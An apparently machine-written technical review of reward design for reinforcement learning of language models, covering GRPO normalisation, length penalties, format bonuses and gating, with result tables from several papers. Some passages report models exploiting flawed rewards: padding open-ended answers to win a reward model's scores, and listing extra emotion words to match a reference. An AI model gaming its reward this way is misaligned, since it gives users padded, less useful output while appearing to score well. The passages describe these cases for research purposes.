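Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and one right answer in a group of eight is penalised. Its reward falls below the group mean, which makes its advantage negative, only if the penalty exceeds 0.57 when four answers are right, or 0.14 when seven are right. A penalty of 0.01 is far too small in both cases. In the example from *DRPO*, the penalty on the third answer is 0.8.

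When every answer in a group is correct, any penalty that distinguishes between them gives some of them negative advantages. The designer partly wants this, since a tie-breaker has to make some correct answers rarer. But the model may also learn to reason less on harder prompts, because it uses the same parameters for all prompts.

*DRPO* avoids this problem by comparing correct answers only with one another. Each correct answer gets a positive weight proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is a reward for brevity and λ sets how strongly length counts. If the maximum length is 8,000 tokens and λ is 0.5, the three correct answers in the example, with 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, get weights of about 1.21, 1.06 and 0.73. The longest answer gets less reinforcement than the others but is never discouraged. λ also has the same effect in every group, because the ratio between two weights depends only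 on λ and the difference between their rewards. On grade-school mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 77 percent fewer tokens and lost 1.1 percent in performance. The next-best method cut tokens by 68 percent and lost 4.3 percent in performance.

In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) solve the problem more directly for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The checker's verdict alone determines whether an advantage is positive or negative, and auxiliary rewards affect only its size. A valid but clumsy proof therefore still gets positive reinforcement.

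### Four ways to change the normalisation

The table shows the effect of each remedy on the earlier groups, with a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. It gives the advantage of a correct 1,000-token answer minus that of a correct 1,600-token answer.

| Method | All four answers right | Two right, two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 2.68 | 0.012 |
| No division | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Division by the whole batch's standard deviation (here 0.5) | 0.012 | 0.012 |
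| Filtering out groups with equal correctness | none | 0.012 |
| Separate normalisation, with a weight of 0.01 for length | 0.027 | 0.020 |

Not dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the designer's exact coefficient, so very small rewards again take effect slowly. This doesn't fully solve the problem when the auxiliary reward depends on the other answers in the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that subtracting the group's mean then changes what training optimises. For example, suppose a designer samples groups of two answers and pays both a bonus if they differ. Both get it or neither does, so subtracting the mean removes it completely. A third of the intended bonus remains in groups of four, and three sevenths in groups of eight.

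The same analysis applies to penalties that compare an answer's length with the average of the others. These penalties sum to zero in every group, so shortening all answers equally gains no reward on average. GRPO still makes answers shorter because each update favours answers that are shorter than the rest.

REINFORCE++ divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the trade-off between length and correctness the same for all prompts. In Wang's experiments, it reached 48.4 percent with the prediction reward and 55.2 percent without it, with one run each, so the reward may have done some harm even though it caused no collapse.

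*DAPO* discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and Chang and colleagues adopt it for this reason. The filter has to check correctness rather than total reward, because a length penalty makes the totals differ within these groups, so a filter on totals would keep them. Filtering also removes the exact ties that a tie-breaker is meant to break. Prompts that the model always solves therefore don't train it to be brief, although shorter answers are least likely to reduce accuracy on those prompts.

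The evidence for filtering is modest. In Wang's household tasks, it prevented the collapse but left the success rate at 39.6 percent, about ten points below the baseline. It also discarded between 23 and 77 percent of the samples at each step. Chang and colleagues found that GRPO needed 250 steps to match the accuracy *DAPO* reached in 50. They attribute the speed to another feature of *DAPO*, a gradual penalty for answers near the length limit, so the comparison provides little evidence about the filter.

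**Separate normalisation.** Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward on its own before adding them up. Their method has three steps:

1. For each reward, subtract its mean over the group and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the weight for that reward, and add the results.
3. Normalise these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

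They illustrate the benefit of separate normalisation with two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one rollout earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. (The figure is 0.71 rather than 1 because they use the sample standard deviation.) Separate normalisation gives that rollout 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both, before the third step.

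*GDPO* applies the weight after the division, so the weight no longer cancels. The designer has to set priorities through the weights, because a coefficient inside the reward still cancels. For example, scoring the right format as 0.01 instead of 1 makes no difference. The method also enlarges trivial differences. Four correct answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens get the same length scores as the four in the first table.

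It doesn't ensure that correct answers have positive advantages either. In the example from *DRPO*, if a simple per-token penalty had the same weight as correctness, the correct 4,000-token answer would get +1 for correctness and −1.35 for length, a total of −0.35. Halving the weight for length would make the total positive.

### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues compared three of these methods on a task where a model calls external software tools. They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question, and repeated each configuration five times. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked that the output had all the required parts in the right order. A correctness reward between −3 and 3 compared the model's tool calls with the reference calls. On a public benchmark of tool use, the average results were:

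| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model learned to call tools about as well as under standard GRPO, but it never learned the format. Since the format score is an average over five runs, all five must have ended at or near zero. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to unstable training.

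The relative size of the two rewards may also have contributed. Correctness had a range of 6 points and format a range of 1, so before the division, differences in correctness were usually much larger than differences in format. The model started with a correct format in only about 5 percent of its benchmark answers, so more than four fifths of groups of four would contain no well-formatted answer and provide no information about format. In the remaining groups, the division strengthens the format signal whenever the correctness scores are close together. This enlargement can allow a model to learn a rare format, although it can also make a small penalty dangerous in other settings.

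The advantage of *GDPO* over GRPO is much smaller, at 4.3 percentage points for format and 2.6 for accuracy. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it shrinks to 0.6 and 1.7 points. Separate normalisation did worse in Wang's household tasks. A version that capped the contribution of the prediction reward avoided the collapse, but on the larger final test two runs reached 27.9 and 32.1 percent, against 42.9 and 40.7 for the matching baselines. Wang attributes the lower scores to this version still scaling near-zero differences in the prediction reward up to a fixed size.

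### The case for keeping the division

The strongest theoretical defence of dividing by the standard deviation comes from Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the curvature of a prompt's objective, which limits how large a training step can safely be, is at most proportional to the variance of its reward. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, that variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and small when p is near 0 or 1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives larger steps to prompts where larger steps are safe. It doubles the step at p = 0.5 and multiplies it by about ten at p = 0.99.

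They prove a better bound on convergence speed when the average standard deviation over prompts and training steps is below 0.4, as it was in the runs they measured. The first version of the proof also assumes that updates for different prompts don't interfere with one another, which held at the start of training but less so later. In experiments on grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the division raised training accuracy after 300 steps by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones, but the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the division made no clear difference.

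Noise in the reward also matters. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits a reward into the true quality of an answer and random error. If several answers are about equally good, most of the spread in their rewards is error, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it. When a learned model scored open-ended answers, dropping this division raised the win rate on one benchmark from 48.7 to 52.6 percent and slightly increased the variety of the answers. Dropping it made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

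Ge and colleagues' theory doesn't extend to auxiliary rewards. It assumes a single reward of 0 or 1, so the standard deviation measures how uncertain the model's success is. In an all-correct group with a length penalty, the standard deviation depends only on the size of the penalty and the spread of lengths, neither of which indicates how large a step is safe. Their argument supports dividing by the standard deviation of the primary reward, which is zero in exactly the groups where the coefficient cancels.

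## What format bonuses and length penalties have done

A format bonus is usually all or nothing, so it has no effect when every rollout for a prompt has the right tags. With 16 rollouts per prompt, 81 percent of prompts have at least one rollout that breaks the format if the model follows it 90 percent of the time, but under 2 percent do if the model follows it 99.9 percent of the time.

A penalty on every token still rewards shorter outputs after training has removed all the superfluous text, so any further cuts have to come out of the reasoning.

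Some designers therefore start the penalty at a threshold. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a paper on reasoning about videos, gives the full length reward to every answer of up to 1,596 tokens and reduces it only between that length and the 4,096-token limit. The paper's stated reason is that rewarding brevity at every length leads models to cut too much. *MAGE* (2026), which trains agents on games and other tasks, penalises only answers longer than half the limit. Its penalty never exceeds 1 point, while success earns 10 points and failure loses 10. The penalty in *ConRub-Med* applies only to the last quarter of the permitted length. Such a penalty has no effect on training when every rollout stays under the threshold.

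### Format and language in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's format reward, which counted as much as correctness, rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags. If both rewards are 0 or 1, a wrong answer with tags scores the same as a right answer without them. But tags take only a few tokens and don't stop an answer from being right, so the best policy earns both rewards in full. Even a format reward this large can therefore be a tie-breaker at the optimum, as long as it doesn't conflict with correctness.

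The engineers tested the later language-consistency reward directly by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that also mixed languages, with and without it. Language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward, but stayed stable with it. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the mathematics results as comparable, so the reward acted as a tie-breaker there. It describes the coding results as slightly worse with the reward, which makes that case a small trade-off.

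This reward was not small either. The engineers added the share of target-language words to the total reward, so raising that share from 90 to 100 percent added a tenth of a point. With their KL coefficient of 0.001, a difference of one percentage point in the share would multiply the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, under the odds rule. They also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty did not keep the policy close to the original model for long.

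Other teams have chosen smaller format rewards. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent add 0.5 for the right format on tasks where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so the format reward is a quarter of the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

Giving form more weight in the reward doesn't guarantee better form. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to write process models (formal descriptions of how a process runs) and rewards their syntactic, pragmatic and semantic quality. The syntax score was 0.926 with equal weights. It fell to 0.662 when syntax had three times the weight of each of the other two qualities, and the model produced similar, mostly rule-breaking output whatever the input. The paper suggests that the uneven weights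 made the reward less informative. This was a training failure rather than a trade-off, because the run did worse on the quality it rewarded most.

### Instruction-following under a reward for correctness

A model rewarded only for correctness can ignore the user's other instructions without losing reward. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how well 23 reasoning models follow such instructions. Their test, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems with added instructions, such as answering in Chinese, avoiding commas or using exactly three bullet points. A program checks whether each response follows all of its instructions. The best model did so only 50.71 percent of the time.

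They then trained four base models with GRPO, once with a reward only for correct answers and once with an extra 0.1 for including the tags around the reasoning. The table gives the share of MathIF problems on which each model followed every instruction, and its average accuracy on the reasoning benchmarks.

| Starting model | Measure | Before training | Correctness only | With format bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
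| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instructions followed | 10.00% | 9.52% | 10.95% |
| | Accuracy | 1.21% | 14.58% | 11.17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions followed | 15.95% | 10.48% | 14.52% |
| | Accuracy | 13.59% | 28.39% | 24.80% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Instructions followed | 9.28% | 8.33% | 7.62% |
| | Accuracy | 18.91% | 24.88% | 23.95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instructions followed | 9.76% | 7.85% | 7.86% |
| | Accuracy | 20.68% | 32.61% | 32.66% |

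Training on correctness doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and cut its instruction-following by a third. Instruction-following declined in all four models, but only Qwen2.5-7B had a large drop, of 23 out of 420 problems. The other three dropped by between two and eight problems, which could easily be chance.

With the bonus, Qwen2.5-7B regained 17 of its 23 lost problems, but its accuracy was 3.6 points lower than without the bonus. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed a similar trade-off. On these results, the designers did not specify the trade-off that the bonus produced, because it rewarded tags and not obeying the user. Fu and colleagues note that models which mark off their reasoning from their answer tend to follow instructions better, which might explain the gain. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, because writing two tags should not make a model worse at mathematics, even though a bonus of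 0.1 is large enough, under the size condition, to outweigh a loss of up to ten points. Differences between training runs may account for part of the loss.

For the two Math models, the bonus made almost no difference to accuracy or instruction-following. (In GDPO's tool-calling runs, a format reward likewise had no effect when GRPO ran without its division.)

Broader training can preserve more of a model's ability to follow instructions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 on IF-Eval, a general instruction-following test, against 86.1 for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same base. DeepSeek's engineers attribute R1's score to the instruction-following data in the final stages of training.

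Fu and colleagues found that models followed fewer instructions when their reasoning was longer. They also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with four limits on response length, cutting off any answer that exceeded the limit and giving it no reward.

| Limit in tokens | Instructions followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.05% | 28.73% |
| 2,000 | 16.43% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 | 16.91% | 40.03% |
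| 8,000 | 14.29% | 39.82% |

A hard token limit is a crude length penalty, since a response that exceeds it by one token loses the whole reward. Lowering the limit from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens did not reduce accuracy, so in that range it worked as a tie-breaker. Lowering it to 1,000 reduced accuracy by 11 points, so there it clearly traded accuracy for brevity.

### L1 and the price of a token

The best-known length penalty for reasoning models is in fact a penalty for missing a target. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add a sentence to each prompt that tells the model how many tokens to think for. During training they draw the number at random from 100 to 4,000. The reward for the version called L1-Exact is

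reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested tokens − actual tokens|

They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, and trained it with GRPO for 700 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems.

With a coefficient of 0.0003 per token, the length penalty is small near the target but large far from it. If two correct answers miss a 2,048-token target by 20 and 60 tokens, their rewards differ by only 0.012. A deviation of 3,333 tokens lowers the reward by a full point, as much as a wrong answer does. When the prompt asks for 512 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores −0.05, below the 0 for a wrong answer of exactly 512.

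Missing the target by 1,000 tokens increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. A model that always wrote 2,050 tokens, the middle of the range, would miss by 975 tokens on average and lose 0.29 points per answer. The largest possible penalty in training is about 1.2 points, more than the 1 point for a correct answer, so the size condition fails for every value gap. In GRPO groups where the answers are all right or all wrong, the penalty coefficient cancels when the rewards are normalized, and only the distance from the target matters.

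The penalty also applies to answers that are shorter than requested. A correct answer of 500 tokens scores only 0.07 when the prompt specifies 3,600. Aggarwal and Welleck intend this, because L1-Exact is supposed to match the requested length even when fewer tokens would be enough.

For users who only want an upper limit, they trained the model for another 120 steps with a second reward and called the result L1-Max:

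reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(α × (token limit − actual tokens) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer always scores 0. With α again at 0.0003, a correct answer at the limit scores 0.5, and one that is 1,667 tokens shorter scores 1. A policy that writes the shorter answers can therefore be right half as often and get the same expected reward, so this version can also favor shorter answers over more accurate ones.

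At the original scale, L1-Exact scored about 1 percent below the same model trained with a 4,000-token limit but no length reward, mostly because of the difficult AIME competition problems. L1-Max matched that model. The average answer was within about 3 percent of the requested length on mathematics problems and within 20 to 40 percent on other subjects. These averages cover whole datasets, so answers that are too long and too short partly cancel, and a typical single answer may miss by more.

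With limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1, a method that forces an unmodified model to stop at the limit. Training with varied length targets seems to teach a model to plan its reasoning to fit the space available.

The loss of accuracy looks larger when L1 is compared with a model that has no length limit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested 7-billion-parameter L1 models against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, both L1 versions scored 59.0 percent, compared with 64.2 for the original, and used about 61 percent fewer tokens. L1-Exact lost 1.1 points on MATH-500, a relatively easy set, and 8.8 points on AIME 2024, from 52.3 to 43.5. L1 is thus close to a tie-breaker on easy problems but loses substantial accuracy on hard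 ones, which is expected because it was designed to trade accuracy for fewer tokens on request.

L1 training may also have the unplanned benefit of improving instruction following. In Fu and colleagues' MathIF results, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview followed all the instructions on 14.5 percent of problems, while both L1 models that Aggarwal and Welleck trained from it did so on 19.8 percent. The L1 models solved fewer problems than DeepScaleR without added instructions (53.8 and 55.5 percent against 58.1) but more with them (42.9 and 45.7 percent against 36.2). L1 training also limited responses to 4,000 tokens, so the length reward may not be the only cause of these differences.

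*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Korean company Naver used the method to train a reasoning model. Naver trained for about 300 steps with the exact penalty, then about 100 with the maximum version to shorten the reasoning where possible. It used five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Such a range makes the choice of coefficient even more important, because at L1's original value, using half of the largest budget would reduce the reward by almost 2.5 points under the exact penalty.

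### Accuracy at different penalty strengths

A single run cannot show whether a length penalty was harmless, because the harm depends on the penalty's strength. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models repeatedly, varying only the form and strength of the length control. They trained two of the models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, without a penalty and with several strengths of Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP). ALP multiplies a per-token penalty by the share of rollouts that solve the prompt, so it penalizes length more on easy prompts than on hard ones.

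Accuracy often rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. Without a penalty, it scored 19.5 percent with answers of over 12,000 tokens. With the best penalty, it scored 24.7 percent with about 6,600. The penalty neither broke a tie nor made a trade-off here, since the shorter answers were also more accurate. (The size of the gain is uncertain, because 24.7 percent is the best result of several settings on a test of 30 problems.)

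The same model showed the opposite result on AIME 2025. Its accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 13.3 to 21.5 percent, so any shortening was a trade-off. Qwen3-1.7B also gained from length there, from 27.4 to 35.6 percent. On the other benchmarks, its accuracy without a penalty equalled or slightly exceeded the best result with one, so a well-chosen penalty at most broke a tie between near-equal policies.

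The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, did best at an intermediate length on all four mathematics benchmarks and on two coding benchmarks. The pattern held when Nohara and colleagues doubled the maximum length in the test to about 64,000 tokens, so the cutoff was not why long answers failed. It also held when they compared runs after equal computing time, which gives the runs with short answers more training steps.

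They explain this by distinguishing a model's most common answer from its individual attempts. They sampled 16 or 64 answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. It was right more often as length increased, even where ordinary accuracy had stopped rising. But the individual answers also became more scattered, and in the longest runs the scatter outweighed the improvement.

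Whether a length penalty lowers accuracy can depend on how people use the model. A penalty that shortens very long reasoning may preserve or even improve accuracy for a user who reads one answer, but it can lower accuracy for a user who samples many answers and takes a majority vote.

Strong penalties can also make training less reliable. At an ALP coefficient of 0.0001, where 10,000 tokens reduce the reward by a full point on a prompt the model always solves, one run failed and Nohara and colleagues had to restart it. The second attempt succeeded with the same settings.

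### A fixed penalty on hard problems

The form of a penalty matters as well as its strength. Li and colleagues compared several forms on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They divided the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and rewarded each step that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer above its previous high. One run used this reward with no length penalty. Another added a penalty for exceeding the median length of the correct answers in the group and spread it evenly over the steps. A further run applied a fixed penalty to every step. The table gives accuracy and average tokens.

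| Benchmark | No length penalty | Penalty above the median | Fixed penalty per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.7%; 2,594 | 86.4%; 2,064 | 83.7%; 1,276 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.1%; 4,169 | 77.8%; 3,469 | 72.8%; 1,899 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5%; 8,027 | 32.9%; 6,568 | 25.2%; 3,264 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.3%; 7,602 | 25.4%; 6,163 | 20.6%; 2,702 |
| OlympiadBench | 42.7%; 6,237 | 44.5%; 5,118 | 43.0%; 2,110 |

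The penalty on above-median lengths shortened answers by about 18 percent on average without reducing accuracy on any of the five benchmarks, so it acted as a tie-breaker. The fixed penalty traded accuracy for shorter answers on four of the five. On AIME 2024, it cut tokens by 59 percent and accuracy by 7.3 points, or about two of the 30 problems.

On OlympiadBench, the fixed penalty removed two thirds of the tokens without reducing accuracy, even though the problems are hard. Long answers to hard problems may therefore contain a lot of useless text, and only a test on the problems in question can show how much of the reasoning is useful.

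The fixed penalty was also much stronger than the other one, judging by the lengths it produced, so the comparison doesn't show how the two forms would differ at equal length. Li and colleagues' full method provides evidence on that. It uses the same total penalty above the median as the evenly spread version but puts more of it on steps that contribute little. Both versions reached an average accuracy of 53.4 percent, but the full method used 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676. On AIME 2025 it scored 23.3 percent, below both the evenly spread version and the run without a penalty.

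A penalty on answers longer than the median differs from one with a fixed threshold because the median falls as the model's correct answers get shorter. About half of the correct answers in a group always exceed the median, so the penalty can keep shortening answers indefinitely, like an ordinary penalty per token.

Li and colleagues also varied the weight of the step rewards and penalties in the full method. On MATH-500, raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.2 cut the average answer length from 3,374 to 1,868 tokens while accuracy stayed above 87.5 percent. Beyond about 0.4, accuracy fell sharply on both sets of AIME problems. Raising the weight from 0.7 to 1.0 shortened AIME 2025 answers only slightly, from 1,455 to 1,318 tokens, and accuracy remained low.

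### A sudden fall in accuracy

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, report an even sharper fall. They give a wrong answer 0 and a correct one

1 + α / √(length in tokens)

The bonus changes quickly with length for short answers and hardly at all for long ones. With α = 4, cutting a correct answer from 400 to 200 tokens adds 0.08 to its reward, while cutting one from 10,000 to 9,800 adds 0.0004. Training used 3,200 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, and each result is an average of three runs. The table shows accuracy and token counts for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

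| α | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6%; 1,629 | 92.4%; 4,141 | 54.7%; 12,816 |
| 1 | 91.6%; 429 | 91.2%; 2,015 | 55.0%; 9,301 |
| 4 | 90.1%; 218 | 91.3%; 1,906 | 55.7%; 9,058 |
| 8 | 91.9%; 139 | 88.5%; 1,362 | 50.7%; 9,618 |
| 10 | 87.6%; 133 | 78.9%; 816 | 42.3%; 7,242 |

Up to α = 4, the bonus was nearly a tie-breaker. It removed 87 percent of the tokens on GSM8K while lowering accuracy by 2.5 points, and 29 percent on AIME 2024 with no loss of accuracy. At α = 8, accuracy began to fall on the harder benchmarks. Between α = 8 and α = 10, it dropped by another 9.6 points on MATH500.

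Part of the saving came from skipping the written thinking entirely, which the model learned to do mainly on problems it could solve without it. The original model wrote out its thinking before every answer. After training, it did so for only 26 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems and 162 of the 500 in MATH500, but still for all 30 from AIME.

The optimal policy can't explain the fall at α = 10, even though the fall looks like a policy jump. Based on average lengths on GSM8K, the model trained at α = 8 would earn about 1.70 per problem under the reward for α = 10. The model trained at α = 10 earns about 1.64, because its accuracy is 4.3 points lower and its responses are only six tokens shorter. Training had overshot and reached a policy that was worse even under the reward used to train it. The training reward did not include accuracy on MATH500 or AIME, so nothing in training protected accuracy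 on those benchmarks.

Ling and colleagues suggest why such collapses happen in methods that subtract a penalty from the reward for correctness. A high coefficient brings the reward for a long correct answer close to zero, barely above the reward for a wrong one. Training then makes long correct answers rarer, and accuracy collapses once answers are shorter than the model's ability allows. Ling and colleagues instead add a bonus, which keeps the reward for every correct answer more than a point above the reward for any wrong one. This helped at moderate strengths but didn't prevent a collapse at α = 10.

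Accuracy fell more gradually in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 81.9 percent on MATH500 at α = 5 to 77.5 at α = 20 and 74.6 at α = 30. At moderate values of α, its accuracy on GSM8K rose, from 76.5 percent before training to 86.3 at α = 5. But the sweep starts at α = 1, so it can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of ordinary training on the same problems. Answer lengths also vary irregularly. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote 182 tokens per GSM8K answer at α = 3 but 291 at α = 5, so even averages of three runs are quite noisy.

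Ling and colleagues used RLOO after trying GRPO and abandoning it because answers shortened very quickly and the model optimised length at the expense of accuracy. They attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The outcome supports the account of group normalisation in a setting where the model was choosing among ways of succeeding, though they give no figures for the abandoned runs.

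### When the reward itself favours padding

All these comparisons use problems with checkable answers. When another model judges the quality of an answer, extra length may raise the primary reward without making the answer any better. A length penalty then corrects for that error in the primary reward, rather than just breaking ties between near-equal policies.

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on a mixture of checkable problems and open-ended requests. A reward model scored each answer to an open-ended request from −5 to 5. Without a length penalty, the 8B model's final answers to these requests grew rapidly, while the thinking before them stayed about the same length.

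Two length penalties applied only to open-ended tasks. The first begins when the final answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the thinking and reaches a full point at 2,048. The second begins when the answer exceeds 1,024 tokens and grows with its length, up to a full point. Both are multiplied by 2, so together they can subtract up to 4 points on a scale that spans 10. With the penalties, the thinking and the final answers grew together, and the answers stayed shorter than before.

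The penalty corrected an error in the primary reward, since the reward model scored padded answers higher. It was therefore not a tie-breaker, and if the extra text had no value to a reader, it wasn't clearly a trade-off either. The penalty had to be larger than the error, so a coefficient small enough to satisfy the size condition would have left the padding in place. Zeng and colleagues compare the lengths with and without the penalty but not the benchmark scores, so the effect on quality remains unmeasured. A model can also avoid the first penalty by thinking at greater length, which they regard as an advantage because they want more reasoning on such tasks.

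A similar fault appeared in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), which trains a model to name the emotions in a recording. The scoring method ignores synonyms, so extra words don't lower the score and may happen to match the reference. As a result, the model produced long lists of emotion words. *AffectGPT-RL* fixed this by multiplying the accuracy score by a factor that falls when the list is too long for the number of reference words.

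Training with a reward model doesn't always cause padding. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares runs trained on different kinds of prompts, using AlpacaEval, a test with open-ended requests. The base model's answers averaged 668 tokens. Training with a reward model shortened them to 400 when the training prompts were mathematical and lengthened them to 729 when the prompts came from chats. Runs that used a program to check answers ended at 434 to 440. On a second open-ended test, correcting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of the runs with open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but didn't change their order. Length therefore explained only a small part of their success.

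Developers can also reduce the bias in the reward model's training data. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model for DeepSeek-R1 on 66,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It kept the lengths of the two groups comparable across the whole dataset so that the reward model would be less likely to treat length as a sign of quality.

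## Designs that put the primary reward first

If a length reward reduces accuracy too much, a designer can lower its weight, but experiments show that the weight may have to fall a long way before the model's behaviour changes. Researchers have therefore looked for forms of reward that protect correctness more directly.

### Why lowering the weight often fails

Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO to normalise rewards separately, tested several reward weights on DeepSeek-R1-7B. A correct answer received 1 point, and any answer of at most 4,000 tokens, right or wrong, received a length reward of 1. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

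On AIME problems, halving the weight changed the share of answers over the limit by only 0.2 percentage points under GRPO and 0.6 under GDPO. A weight of 0.75 changed it slightly more, by 0.4 and 1.3 points, so the share didn't move steadily with the weight. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

According to Liu and colleagues, a model learns the easier reward first, almost regardless of the weights. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with equal weights, it earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

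The size condition suggests another reason. With a weight of w on length, an answer over the limit has the higher expected reward only if its chance of being right is more than w higher. That means a lead of 50 percentage points at a weight of 0.5, and 25 points at 0.25. If few problems have a gap that large, most of the weights in the test lead to the same policy. (The thresholds are exact only for the summed reward, since GDPO applies its weights after normalising.)

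Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, needed a much more extreme ratio. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GDPO on correctness, reasoning quality and conciseness. With equal weights, its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 71.1 to 55.9 percent, and its average answer shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200. With 25 times as much weight on correctness as on each of the other rewards, accuracy fell only to 70.0 percent.

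### A gate on the length reward

A gate pays the length reward only for correct answers. Liu and colleagues' version makes the total

reward = correctness × (1 + w × within limit)

where both terms are 0 or 1. A wrong answer now earns nothing for being short.

Suppose w is 1 and short answers to a hard problem are right 10 percent of the time, while long ones are right 30 percent of the time. Short answers earn a higher average reward without the gate (1.10 to 0.30), but long answers earn more with it (0.30 to 0.20). The gate still doesn't give accuracy strict priority. On a problem where short answers are right 45 percent of the time and long ones 80 percent, short answers earn more even with the gate (0.90 to 0.80). Long answers earn more only if they are right more than 1 + w times as often, so a designer who wants smaller differences in accuracy to outweigh the length bonus has to lower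 w.

The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B with w set to 1. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers over 4,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with gate | GDPO | GDPO with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4%; 85.6% | 50.2%; 2.1% | 53.3%; 29.2% | 53.1%; 0.2% | 57.7%; 12.3% |
| AMC | 82.9%; 57.2% | 83.8%; 0.6% | 82.9%; 8.6% | 84.0%; 0.3% | 85.9%; 3.8% |
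| MATH | 93.6%; 26.0% | 94.1%; 0.5% | 93.2%; 2.7% | 93.9%; 0.1% | 93.9%; 1.4% |
| Minerva | 49.8%; 41.8% | 53.2%; 0.2% | 53.2%; 2.5% | 53.8%; 0.1% | 53.4%; 1.0% |
| Olympiad | 58.2%; 60.6% | 60.2%; 1.1% | 59.1%; 10.3% | 59.7%; 0.4% | 60.8%; 6.2% |

On AIME, the hardest benchmark relative to its length limit, the gate recovered accuracy by letting more answers run long. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points under GDPO and 3.1 under GRPO, but AIME has only 30 problems, so even the larger gain amounts to between one and two problems. The benefit elsewhere is doubtful. Under GRPO, the gate lowered accuracy by about a point on three of the other four benchmarks, even though more answers ran over the limit.

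The gate also made the weight w useful again. As Liu and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.25, the share of answers over the limit rose steadily under both algorithms.

Jang and colleagues also trained their model with gated rewards for reasoning quality and conciseness. With equal weights, it reached about 73.4 percent accuracy, compared with 55.9 percent for ungated GDPO. Its gain in conciseness was about half that of a model that specialised in conciseness.

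A gate limits only the reward it applies to. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to programs that passed every test, but gave another reward to any program that ran without errors. Adding this ungated reward to GDPO cut the share of faulty programs on the CodeContests benchmark from 13.2 to 2.5 percent, and the pass rate barely changed. On the Taco benchmark, it cut the share from 36.2 to 28.0 percent, but the pass rate fell from 48.4 to 45.1 percent.

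### When every answer is correct

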